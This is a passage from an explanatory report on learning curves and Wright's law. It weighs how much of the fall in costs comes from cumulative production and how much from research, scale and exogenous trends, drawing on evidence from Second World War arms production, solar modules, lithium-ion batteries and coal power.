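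The broadest evidence, from American arms production in the Second World War, suggests that increased production lowers costs but accounts for only about half of the decline. Peacetime records are much harder to interpret because lower prices raise sales, costs also fall for reasons unrelated to production, and cumulative production usually grows so steadily that its effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of time.

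### Cheaper products sell more

The What's New Under the Sun article *How useful are learning curves, really?* uses an imaginary solar industry to illustrate reverse causality, where falling costs lead to more production. In this example, research cuts the cost of panels by 20% every two years, regardless of how many are made, and each 20% cut in price doubles demand.

| Two years starting in | Price, 1976 = 100 | Output (megawatts) | Cumulative production at the end (megawatts) |
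|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1978 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1980 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1982 | 51 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Cost can fall by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, a perfect experience curve, even if something other than production is causing the fall. In that case, a subsidy that doubled output would not change the cost.

The exponent in this example depends only on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists call the percentage rise in demand for each 1% fall in price the elasticity of demand. Here it is about 3.1, and the exponent is its reciprocal, 0.322. If buyers had been half as responsive, the exponent would have been twice as high, even with the same panels and the same research.

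### Nordhaus's model

Demand also grows for reasons other than price, such as rising incomes, and production may well have some effect on cost. Nordhaus's model allows for both:

m = h + bg

g = εm + z

Here m is the annual rate of decline in cost, h is the exogenous trend and b is the true Wright exponent. Production grows at the rate g, the elasticity of demand is ε, and z is the rate at which demand would grow if the price never changed. Everything grows exponentially, so cumulative production also grows at the rate g.

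Cheaper products sell more, and selling more makes them cheaper, so the two equations have to be solved together:

m = (h + bz)/(1 - bε)

g = (εh + z)/(1 - bε)

An analyst who sees only costs and production divides one by the other:

estimated exponent = m/g = (h + bz)/(εh + z)

Nordhaus gives an example with an elasticity of 1, an exogenous trend of 1% a year and demand that would grow by 4% a year at constant prices. The first two rows of the table are his, and each of the other rows changes one number from the second row.

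| True exponent | Exogenous trend | Elasticity | Estimated exponent | True learning rate | Estimated learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.20 | 0% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.40 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 16% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.33 | 16% | 21% |

The estimate is right only when there is no exogenous trend. Otherwise the analyst attributes the whole fall in cost to production, including the part that would have happened anyway. In the first row, production has no effect on cost, but the analyst would still estimate a sizable learning rate.

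The error in this model gets smaller as demand becomes more elastic, because the exogenous fall in cost then leads to more production and cost appears to fall less with each doubling. The bias remains upward as long as b times ε is below 1, which here means an elasticity below 4. Elastic demand is mainly a problem when costs fluctuate, which they don't do in Nordhaus's model.

### Including time does not solve the problem

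Estimating the effects of time and production together can still give badly wrong results if buyers respond to price. Suppose a product's cost falls quickly in some years and slowly in others because of research, and production has no effect on it. In the years when the cost falls quickly, buyers purchase more, and the logarithm of cumulative production grows by an extra 0.05.

| Year | Fall in log cost | Growth in log cumulative production without the response | Actual growth |
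|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Fitting a Wright exponent and an exogenous trend to the actual growth gives an exponent of 0.4, or a learning rate of 24%, and a trend that raises log cost by 0.01 a year. The true values are an exponent of zero and a trend that lowers log cost by 0.10 a year. Fitting to the growth without the response gives the correct values for both. In an industry growing this fast, an elasticity of about 2 is enough to produce the error.

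Thompson simulated the same problem in a 2012 paper. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it, he made demand elastic and made cost depend only on time and on shocks that persist from one period to the next. Regressing cost on experience still produced an apparent effect of experience. Persistence probably makes this false effect larger, because when cost stays low for several years, buyers have time to respond and cumulative production has time to grow. Most real cost records have such shocks.

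Steady growth makes estimation even harder because it leaves very little variation to estimate from. Nordhaus fitted the model to American business productivity from 1948 to 2007, with and without a time trend. With cumulative output alone, the exponent was 0.28. Adding time raised it to 2.15, which would imply a learning rate of 77%. When he repeated this for 34 separate industries, the exponents estimated with and without the trend had a correlation of 0.009, so they were practically unrelated.

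Energy researchers have had the same problem. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite Papineau's 2006 study of renewable energy in several countries, in which adding a time trend greatly reduced the apparent effect of experience. Söderholm and Sundqvist got similar results in 2007, though not in every version of their model. When they included research spending, adding a time trend mainly reduced the apparent effect of research and left the experience exponent fairly stable.

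### Why wartime orders help

The Second World War changed American arms production suddenly and on a vast scale. The United States Army had 189,839 men in September 1939 and more than 1.4 million by the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942.

Military needs drove these orders, and price had little influence on them. In 1940 officials used twelve criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 they used three, beginning with speed of delivery, and had dropped price. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

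Production also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so it did not simply increase with time. Ford was making 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer the following spring, yet the hours of labour in each car kept falling. That counts against the idea that a high rate of output was keeping costs down. This example can't separate the effect of experience from that of time, since both kept increasing. To separate them, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer needed many products with different production histories.

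The effects of time, monthly production and cumulative production still can't be separated perfectly, because the three are correlated. Their correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.86 in this data, whereas they were all above 0.9 in an older study of the chemical industry.

### Three sets of wartime records

The most detailed records are 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 cover aircraft at particular plants and come from the Army Air Forces source that Alchian used. Five cover ships, and 23 come from Ford's archives and mostly cover vehicles and engines.

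Labour is only part of cost, so Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also assembled total unit costs for 523 products, from bombers to ammunition. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The handbook gives one early and one late figure for each product. The third dataset is ten monthly price indices for contracts that the War Department and its branches placed between January 1942 and August 1945.

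In each set, they estimated one Wright exponent and one exogenous trend for all the products together. The table shows the exponents as learning rates.

| Records | Learning rate without an exogenous trend | Learning rate with one | Exogenous fall in log cost per month | Trend's share of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 0.022 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 0.004 | 60% |
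| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 0.004 | 54% |

For labour, log hours per unit fell by an average of 0.066 a month. The exogenous trend accounts for 0.022 of that, or a third. The other 0.044 comes from growth in cumulative production, and is the monthly rise in log cumulative production (0.201) multiplied by the exponent (0.217). Monthly output had a negligible effect once time and experience were accounted for, so there was no convincing sign of economies of scale.

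The study's estimates support attributing only about half of the decline in prices to cumulative experience. Our World in Data goes further, concluding from the study that experience drove the decline. For a typical product, the experience gained from doubling cumulative production cut the whole unit cost by about 4%, far less than the 20% that forecasters often assume.

The shares depend on how fast cumulative production grows. It grew by about 20% a month in the labour data, but has grown by less than 3% a month for solar modules. At the solar rate, with the same exponent and trend, experience would have accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in labour hours.

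The trend is also probably not wholly exogenous. A fall of 0.022 a month in log hours is 23% a year, while Nordhaus's figures put the exogenous trend for American business after the war at about 1% a year. General progress from outside the arms industry can't explain such a gap. New machinery and methods copied from other factories probably account for part of it, and the war orders paid for much of the machinery. In that case the orders lowered costs by more than the experience share suggests. A 1993 study of factories by Bahk and Gort also supports a role for new machinery, because the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed once they accounted for how new the equipment was.

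### How firm the estimates are

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had to estimate how much experience the factories had before the war. American firms had built about 60,000 aircraft by then and built about 300,000 during it, so for the unit cost data they assumed that prior experience with each model equalled 20% of its wartime output. They therefore credited the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter with 680 built, with experience equivalent to building 136 aircraft. Other assumptions often gave the exogenous trend a larger role, but raising its share above about 70% required implausible ones.

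The contract prices provide the weakest evidence of the three data sets. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer left out the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other ordinary goods, because its prices rose. They also left out two broader totals, so their estimate uses seven series. When they allowed each series its own trend, the estimated effect of experience disappeared, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out their main estimate. The labour data still showed an effect under the same test.

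The unit costs may not be adjusted for inflation, which averaged about 6% a year for most of the war. If they aren't, rising prices would hide part of the exogenous decline in costs, but adding a producer price index to the regressions did not change the main results.

Wartime production was unusual in ways that could make the effect of output on cost look larger or smaller than it normally is. The government generally renegotiated prices after the work to match actual costs, which gave firms little reason to economise, although an efficient supplier could hope for further orders. Factories also made long runs of nearly fixed designs, which makes learning on the shop floor easier than frequent redesigns do. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly data on research spending, but they think it went mostly into better weapons, which may have raised unit costs instead of lowering them.

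The percentages in the table come from the 2020 working paper by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer. In the version published in 2022, they still attribute the decline to experience and exogenous progress "in roughly similar proportions". The 2020 paper did not correct the labour series for pre-war experience. The accompanying *Online Appendix for “Can stimulating demand drive costs down?”* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) adds an estimate of that experience, so the figure of 33% may have changed.

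### Liberty ships

Studies of individual factories can examine what cumulative production is a proxy for. The Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers, was long a favourite example of learning. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to what workers and organisations had learned from building the ships.

In a draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) examined the records of Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker had risen as capital per worker rose and as the quality of the ships fell. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. In the published paper, Thompson (2001) reports that including the new data on capital changes the estimated rate of learning, and that the yards had gained some of their productivity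 by lowering quality.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer read the paper as showing that most of the improvement came from capital. This result weakens the case for learning more than the case for large orders, because a yard installs more equipment when it has a long run of ships to build, much as Wright had said of tooling in 1936. But measuring only labour hours exaggerates the saving, since the equipment costs money too.

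Management also mattered. Wartime figures show that the pace of improvement differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard. Two yards that had built the same number of ships could have very different costs.

### The B-17

The B-17 bomber, which Boeing built at its Plant No. 2 in Seattle, is a clearer case because Boeing had frozen the basic design, the plant made almost nothing else, and the government was the only customer. The first five aircraft of the production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 this had fallen to 15,316 hours.

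Labour per aircraft then rose by 39%. Boeing was cutting B-17 output and converting the plant to the larger B-29, and the aircraft it delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each. Wright's law alone cannot account for this rise, because cumulative production can't fall.

Mishina fitted the law to these 40 months and got an exponent of 0.472, a learning rate of 28%. The fit accounted for 92% of the variation. But when he added further variables, including monthly output, the exponent dropped to 0.052, too small to distinguish from zero. He concluded that cumulative production was not the source of the improvement.

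Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer reply that this finding does not hold in their larger data set. Ford's armoured cars, for example, kept getting quicker to build after output had dropped. The B-17 figures are also consistent with a kind of learning that a plant can lose. If Boeing moved its experienced workers to the B-29, hours per B-17 would rise even though experience had earlier brought them down.

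The bomber also shows why labour hours are a poor stand-in for cost. Hours per aircraft fell by 89%, but the price fell by only 40%. According to Mishina, the government paid $242,200 for its first aircraft of the production version and $144,824 for its last. Materials made up most of the total cost, and the later aircraft were better equipped.

### Factories short of capacity

The wartime natural experiment is valid only if orders did not depend on costs. This assumption is reasonable for the war effort as a whole but much less so for a single plant. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, shows that officials sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver quickly. In ordinary learning regressions on aircraft plants, productivity therefore improves before the extra orders arrive, which is a clear sign of reverse causality. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer concede that their argument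 is weaker for individual firms, and most of their labour series describe individual plants.

Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using an instrument, a variable that affects demand for a plant's aircraft but isn't affected by what the plant does. For a plant making fighters, he used the number of fighters that all the other plants in the country made that month. Whether the country needed more fighters or more bombers depended on military strategy, so changes in that number should be unrelated to any one plant's efficiency.

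His data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. Each extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of 1% in the average plant. Demand still caused improvement after the correction for reverse causality. Productivity means physical output for a given amount of labour and capital, adjusted for how hard the plant was using its machines, so the gain does not simply reflect longer shifts or more equipment.

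In the year after an increase in demand, productivity grew 60 to 100% more in plants that had started the war close to full capacity than in plants with spare capacity. The busier plants were more likely to switch from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, although Ilzetzki calls that evidence suggestive. They also moved about 10% of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months, and kept absenteeism from rising as much as it did in other plants.

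On this account, managers look for better methods when they can't meet their orders any other way, so experience does not lower costs automatically. If the same is true in peacetime, a subsidy will lower costs less in an industry with idle factories. Solar manufacturers have had idle factories since Chinese firms overbuilt, so extra orders now might mostly use this spare capacity.

### Progress without production

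Funk and Magee showed in 2015 that some technologies improve before anyone sells them, so production cannot be the only cause of progress. The remaining explanations for this early improvement are research inside firms and advances in basic science. Production may still matter after a product reaches the market, which is when most subsidies and large orders come.

The effects of research and production on cost can also be hard to separate. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied individual products of a large chemical company and found that cost and experience were most closely linked for products the company had run research projects on how to make. A cheaper process is worth more to a firm that expects to make more of the product. Large orders could therefore lower costs by making research worthwhile, even if nobody learned anything on the production line.

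Levitt, List and Syverson found direct evidence of people learning on the line at a car plant. The plant had just been redesigned, and it installed no major new technology during the year they observed. Defects fell quickly at first and then more slowly, in a straight line on logarithmic axes. What's New Under the Sun describes some of the fixes. Two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly, so staff traced the fault to variation in a moulded component and solved it by slightly changing the plastic. Another part was sometimes not bolted down properly, so they changed the procedure and had other workers check the bolt.

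Halfway through the year, the plant added a second shift. On its first full day, after a week of training, the new shift matched the first shift's defect rate. The plant's procedures already included what its staff had learned, so newcomers could use it immediately. This is good evidence that production can cause improvement, but it concerns defects in one factory and doesn't give a learning rate for cost.

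### What half would mean for solar power

If half of the past fall in solar module costs came from an exogenous trend, the Wright exponent would be 0.19 instead of 0.38, and each doubling of cumulative production would cut the cost by 12% instead of 23%. Applying the wartime split to solar is a guess. Manufacturers have changed the cells and the way they make them, and What's New Under the Sun cautions against relying on learning by doing when a product needs a completely new manufacturing method. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also found that the effect of experience varied widely between products, and they advise governments to check that a particular product has a favourable record before paying for more of it.

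How much a subsidized order lowers later costs depends on the exponent and on the order's size relative to everything made so far. Adding a tenth to the world's installed solar panels, or about 240 gigawatts, would lower the cost of later modules by about 3.6% with an exponent of 0.38, and by 1.8% with 0.19. For concentrated solar power, an order of 8.4 gigawatts would double cumulative production, which would lower later costs by about 21% even with half the estimated exponent.

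## What would make costs follow a power law or an exponential?

Costs follow a power law if engineers search for improvements at random, because each improvement then takes longer to find than the last. They follow an exponential if engineers keep finding improvements at a steady pace and each cuts costs by the same percentage. Factory growth can produce either curve. Engineers who traced the causes of falling solar module and battery cell costs attributed most of the savings to research and scale, and less than a tenth to what factories learned from routine production.

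### Random search

In 1986 the economist John Muth explained falling costs as the result of a search. In his model, factory staff try methods drawn at random from a fixed set and keep one only if it is cheaper than the current method.

Suppose a step in a process can cost anything from $0 to $1, and a new method is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. After n tries, the expected cost of the best method is

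1/(n + 1)

If each try draws a cost uniformly at random between zero and $1, n tries divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the lowest cost is the length of the first gap. The expected lowest cost is therefore 50 cents after one try, 10 cents after nine and 1 cent after 99. Once n is large, doubling the number of tries roughly halves the expected lowest cost, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

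When the current method costs 10 cents, one try in ten beats it, and a successful try cuts the cost to 5 cents on average. At 1 cent, only one try in a hundred succeeds. A successful try still halves the cost on average, but it takes ten times as long to find.

The costs don't have to be equally likely. If the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, the exponent is 1/γ, so a higher γ means cheap methods are rarer and progress is slower. But a power law requires some methods with costs close to zero. If the cheapest possible method costs 30 cents, the curve flattens as it approaches 30 cents. Muth argued that improvement of a fixed design slows down and eventually stops.

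### Products with linked parts

An exponent of 1 means a learning rate of 50%, which is too high for most products. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues showed that links between parts can explain a lower rate. They simplified a model that Auerswald and colleagues had published in 2000 enough to solve it with algebra.

In their model, the cost of a product is the sum of the costs of its parts. Redesigning one part changes the costs of d parts, including itself. At each attempt, an engineer picks a part at random and draws new costs for all d parts, then keeps the new design only if their combined cost falls. After many attempts, total cost follows a power law in the number of attempts, with the exponent

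b = 1/(γd)

For example, suppose three linked parts cost 20 cents each, and each part's new cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, so γ is 1. A redesign succeeds only if the three new costs total less than 60 cents, which has a chance of 0.6³/6, or 3.6% (about one in 28). Once the parts cost 10 cents each, the chance falls to 0.3³/6, or one in 222. Halving the cost therefore makes success eight times rarer, compared with twice as rare for a part with no links.

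| Parts affected by a redesign (d) | Exponent (b) | Learning rate | Increase in total attempts needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% | 8 times |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16% | 16 times |
| 6 | 0.17 | 11% | 64 times |

The row for three parts is close to Wright's 80% curve. This match is weak evidence for the model, because nobody has a good way to measure γ separately, and a suitable choice of γ and d can match any learning rate.

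The number of parts doesn't affect the exponent, although a product with more parts takes longer to settle into the power law. The links between parts matter more, especially when they vary from part to part. A part whose redesign would disturb many others can still get cheaper quickly if engineers can change it by redesigning a less connected part linked to it. Without such a link, the part becomes a bottleneck, and its cost eventually makes up most of the total. In simulations of a product with seven parts, total cost fell steadily when four parts were equally slow to improve, but with a single bottleneck it stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly.

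McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers use science and their knowledge of the present design rather than searching blindly. If attempts in the model built on the present design, the model might no longer produce the same power law.

### Attempts, production and time

The power law in these models relates cost to the number of attempts, not to production. It becomes Wright's law if attempts are proportional to cumulative production, for example if a factory tries one new idea for every thousand units it makes.

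The same search produces Moore's law if the total number of attempts grows exponentially. If the exponent is 1/3 and the log of total attempts rises by 0.30 a year, log cost falls by 0.10 a year. This is Sahal's identity with attempts in place of production. If engineers make the same number of attempts every year, progress slows, as it does under Wright's law when annual production stays flat.

Random search therefore explains why cost might be a power law of effort, but not why production should be the right measure of effort. McNerney and colleagues list investment, research spending and time as alternatives, and note that researchers disagree about which is best.

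### A constant percentage each year

Steady research makes cost fall exponentially if each success cuts the current cost by the same percentage. Suppose a firm runs ten research projects a year, one in five succeeds, and each success cuts the cost of its product by 5%. With two successes a year, cost falls by 9.75% annually, so the exponential rate of decline, m, is 0.103 per year. Cost keeps falling at that rate as long as the firm keeps up its research and the projects stay equally productive.

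The assumption that the projects stay equally productive is the hard one to justify. It means that cutting a cost from $1 to 95 cents is no harder than cutting it from $100 to $95 was. In random search, the later cut would be far harder.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, give a reason why inventors might not run out of improvements. In their model, new ideas come from combining old ones, so every success adds material for further combinations. Each year, every idea is paired with one other on average, and a pair produces a new idea with probability P. A pool of 1,000 ideas makes 500 pairs. If P is 25%, they yield 125 new ideas, and the pool grows by 12.5%. In general, the logarithm of the number of ideas rises each year by

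ln(1 + P/2)

which is 0.118 in this example.

All technologies draw on the same pool but benefit from it at different rates. Basnet and Magee multiply the pool's growth rate by A/d, where d is again the number of linked parts and A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in the design. Shrinking a chip's features makes its transistors faster and fits more of them into the same space, so computation per unit of volume rises with roughly the cube of the reduction in size, and A is 3. For a blast furnace, A is about 1. If the pool grows at 0.118 a year, a technology with an A of 3 and no links between parts (d = 1) would improve at 0.35 a year, and one with an A of 1 and four linked parts at 0.03. Actual rates in the 28 areas of technology that Magee and colleagues studied ranged from 3% to 65% a year.

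The combinations can run out. If no combination may use the same basic idea twice, five basic ideas allow 31 combinations and ten allow 1,023. Basnet and Magee assume that science occasionally supplies new basic ideas. In simulations that started with five basic ideas, the pool grew at a rate of 0.123 a year when new ones arrived often and 0.039 a year when they arrived rarely.

This model produces exponential progress only if effort keeps growing. The pool of 1,000 ideas grows to about 3,250 in ten years, so inventors have to test more than three times as many pairs each year as at the start. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that progress would stall if they didn't, and point out that patents, research spending and the number of engineers have all grown roughly exponentially. The growing pool then supplies ideas for the same kind of search through linked parts that McNerney and colleagues described.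 Progress is exponential in time because a power law acts on exponentially growing effort.

The model also gives a possible reason why technologies that improve quickly have larger shocks, a pattern that Farmer and Lafond found but could not explain. If the randomness comes from how ideas are generated, A/d multiplies both the shocks and the trend.

In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) tested how links between a technology's parts affect its rate of improvement. They counted six words, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", in the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 areas of technology. They took frequent use of these words as a sign that changing one part caused trouble elsewhere. The rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, so the measure accounts for about a third of the variation.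 The result fits the theory, but the measure is crude. Patent writers in aviation may use different language from those in medical imaging for reasons unrelated to linked parts. Basnet and Magee also had to leave out genome sequencing because chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count.

### Economies of scale

A larger factory often makes each unit more cheaply, even if nobody has learned anything. It spreads shared costs over more output and lets workers specialise. Larger furnaces and tanks also tend to cost less per unit of capacity, because their capacity depends on their volume, while the cost of building them depends mostly on their surface area. Doubling a tank's volume without changing its shape increases its surface area by only 59%.

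Blast furnaces come close to this. Basnet and Magee cite a 1974 finding by Bela Gold that doubling a furnace's capacity raises its cost by 60%, so the cost per unit of capacity falls by 20%. If a steel industry doubled the size of its furnaces every time its cumulative production doubled, a plot of furnace cost per unit of capacity against cumulative production would show a learning rate of 20%, even though the saving came entirely from size.

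When production grows exponentially, the effects of scale and experience are hard to tell apart because annual output is a constant fraction of cumulative production. A power law in one is then also a power law in the other, with the same exponent. This is why Goddard could propose a formula based on annual rather than cumulative production. If factories grow by a fixed percentage each year, economies of scale also produce Moore's law.

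The difference matters to a new competitor. A firm that builds a large factory gets the benefit of scale without a long history of production. But the benefit disappears if the industry goes back to small factories.

### Breaking down the cost of solar modules

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives an equation for the cost of a solar module in terms of engineering quantities, such as the module's efficiency and the amount of silicon it uses. The paper applies the equation to data for 1980, 2001 and 2012. Cost fell from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

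When several quantities change at once, their effects multiply, so the analyst needs a rule for dividing up the saving. Kavlak and colleagues divide it in proportion to the change in each quantity's logarithm. If the weight of a part falls by half and its price per kilogram falls by 80%, its cost falls from $50 to $5. Their method attributes about $13.50 of the $45 saving to the lower weight and about $31.50 to the lower price.

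They then assigned each change to a broader cause. Research covers anything that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line. Learning by doing covers small improvements that came from repeating routine production. Scale includes larger factories and materials bought more cheaply in bulk.

| Change in solar modules, 1980 to 2012 | Share of the fall in cost | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
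| Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2% | 23% | Research |
| Materials other than silicon got cheaper | 21% | Half research, half scale |
| Silicon got cheaper | 16% | Other causes until 2001, then scale |
| Cells used less silicon | 14% | Research |
| Wafers got larger | 11% | Research |
| Factories got larger | 11% | Scale |
| Usable share of output (yield) rose from 75% to 95% | 7% | Learning by doing |
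| Remaining change in factory costs | -4% | Other causes |

Altogether, research accounts for 59% of the fall, scale for 22% and learning by doing for 7%.

These are shares of a fall measured in dollars, and 89% of that fall took place before 2001. Wright's law describes percentage falls, and the later years matter much more when the fall is measured that way. Between 2001 and 2012, research and scale each contributed a little under half. Weighting the two periods by the fall in the logarithm of cost lowers research's share for the whole period to about 54%, raises scale's to about 30%, and leaves learning by doing at 7%.

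The shares also depend on judgement. Engineers may have learned to cut thinner wafers partly from routine production. The share from learning by doing would rise to 20% if it produced half the savings from larger wafers and lower silicon use. Gregory Nemet's 2006 study attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8%. Nemet assumed that every cost falls as factories grow. Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, and estimated that each doubling of factory size cut those costs by 17% per module.

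Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that Kavlak and colleagues' method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Kavlak and colleagues can calculate how much gains in efficiency lowered costs, but not whether anyone would have achieved those gains without such encounters.

### Batteries and borrowed inventions

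In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the same method to cylindrical battery cells. They estimated that the cost fell from about $810 a kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to $210 in the early 2010s, in 2018 dollars.

| Cause | Solar modules, 1980 to 2012 | Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 59% | 54% |
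| Scale | 22% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 2% |
| Other causes | 12% | 14% |

The largest saving, 38%, came from packing more charge into each cell. The cathode of a standard cell held 1.7 ampere-hours in the late 1990s and 3.1 in the early 2010s, so the same metal can could store nearly twice as much energy. Cheaper cathode materials contributed another 18%. Larger factories contributed only about 8%, so most of the 30% attributed to economies of scale depends on the assumption that bulk production and buying made materials cheaper.

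Ziegler and colleagues suggest that batteries improved quickly partly because manufacturers could often change an electrode material without redesigning the rest of the cell. In the model of linked parts, this corresponds to a low d. But nobody has yet counted the links in a battery cell to test the idea.

In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) matched individual inventions to the quantities in a cost model for whole solar systems. They identified 81 that had affected costs since 1970, most of them from outside the solar industry, according to the trade publication pv magazine. The list includes legal innovations (Santa Fe Institute, *Wide range of innovations contributed to costs of photovoltaic systems*). It is not complete, because the team chose examples from published work and expert advice to explain why costs fell (TaiyangNews,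 *MIT*, 2025).

A count of inventions doesn't show how much money each one saved. Kavlak and colleagues (2018) estimated that developments outside the solar industry accounted for at most 23% of the fall in module cost. Both findings can be true if solar firms needed a lot of their own research to use borrowed ideas. Progress in other industries could also plausibly produce an exogenous trend, because chipmakers would have learned to grow and slice silicon crystals even if nobody had bought a solar panel.

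### How much of Wright's law is learning?

Lafond and colleagues often use "Wright's law" instead of "learning curve" because they don't want to imply a particular cause. The engineering studies support that choice. Solar modules have a learning rate of 23%, but if learning by doing accounts for 7% of the fall in log cost, it lowers cost by only about 2% per doubling of cumulative production. Even if it accounted for 20%, it would lower cost by only about 5% per doubling.

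These low figures partly reflect a narrow definition. If workers discover a problem during ordinary production and engineers solve it on an experimental line, the saving counts as research. Ziegler and colleagues note that the Japanese firms that made most of the early lithium-ion cells combined research and production closely, which makes the two especially hard to separate. Much of what counts as research in these studies could fit Arrow's idea that production creates knowledge.

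A growing market also pays for private research and larger factories. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the solar market contributed about 60% of the fall in module cost. They assume that private firms were responsible for half the savings from research, and that the policies caused all of the private research, economies of scale and learning by doing. If private research had saved nothing, the figure would be about 30%. Both figures are probably too high, since some of the market would have existed without the policies.

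A single Wright exponent therefore combines the effects of several causes, and their importance can change. Research accounted for about 61% of the savings in solar module costs before 2001 and 43% afterwards, while scale's share rose from 19% to 47%. Kavlak and colleagues think module costs fell fairly steadily because no single cause dominated.

The mix of causes affects how a government should design a subsidy. Workers can learn from any order, but firms are unlikely to build a larger factory or start a long research project unless they expect demand to last. A subsidy that could end at any time may therefore lower costs by less than one that pays for the same number of units on a schedule manufacturers trust.

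## When do the trends slow, stop or reverse?

A cost trend slows when the parts of a product that are getting cheaper become a small share of its total cost. It can reverse when a raw material becomes scarce, when builders keep changing the design, or when a factory loses experience. These cases look similar at first in total cost data, although some last a year and others two decades.

### How a fixed cost bends the line

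Suppose a product costs $100 today. Of that, $20 pays for a raw material whose price never changes, and the other $80 has a learning rate of 20%. The total cost is

c = 20 + 80 x^(-0.322)

where x is cumulative production as a multiple of today's.

| Doublings from today | Part that gets cheaper | Raw material | Total cost | Fall in total at the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80.00 | $20 | $100.00 | 16% |
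| 5 | $26.21 | $20 | $46.21 | 11% |
| 10 | $8.59 | $20 | $28.59 | 6% |
| 15 | $2.81 | $20 | $22.81 | 2% |

The slowdown is hard to see in the early data. Over the first five doublings, every total cost lies within 2% of a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a learning rate of about 14%. Extending that line gives a cost of $21 after ten doublings, but the true cost is $28.59. After fifteen doublings, the line gives less than $10, which is below the cost of the raw material alone. If yearly shocks were as large as those for solar modules, nobody could detect the slowdown after five doublings.

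A raw material with a fluctuating price also makes a product's total cost more volatile as its other costs fall. If the material's price rises by 50%, the product costs 10% more today, but would cost 35% more after ten doublings of cumulative production.

### Coal

McNerney and colleagues found this pattern in American coal power. They calculated the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour as

fuel cost = (coal price + transport price) / (energy density × efficiency)

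where energy density is the heat in a ton of coal and efficiency is the share of that heat that the plant turns into electricity.

The earliest coal plants had efficiencies below 3%. By the 1960s the average was 32 to 34%, so a kilowatt-hour took less than a tenth as much coal. This was the main reason fuel costs fell until about 1970. Average efficiency then stayed flat for half a century. The steam cycle in current designs has a theoretical limit of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by a factor of roughly 0.7, to 32%. Hotter steam at higher pressure would raise the limit, but the gains are small relative to the cost of the materials. Physical limits can't fully explain the plateau, because European and Japanese plants kept improving.

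Once efficiency stalled, fuel cost depended mostly on the price of coal, which had fluctuated without a trend since 1882. McNerney and colleagues consider this normal for a traded commodity, because traders would exploit any easily predictable rise or fall until it disappeared. At 33% efficiency, a ton of typical coal yields about 2,300 kilowatt-hours. If the coal costs $46 a ton delivered, fuel alone costs 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, regardless of what the plant costs to build.

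The cost of building coal-fired power plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. A forecaster in 1970 who extrapolated from the previous 68 years of decline would have missed the reversal. McNerney and colleagues conclude that even if construction costs started falling again, coal prices would set a fluctuating floor under the cost of the electricity.

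### Silicon and lithium

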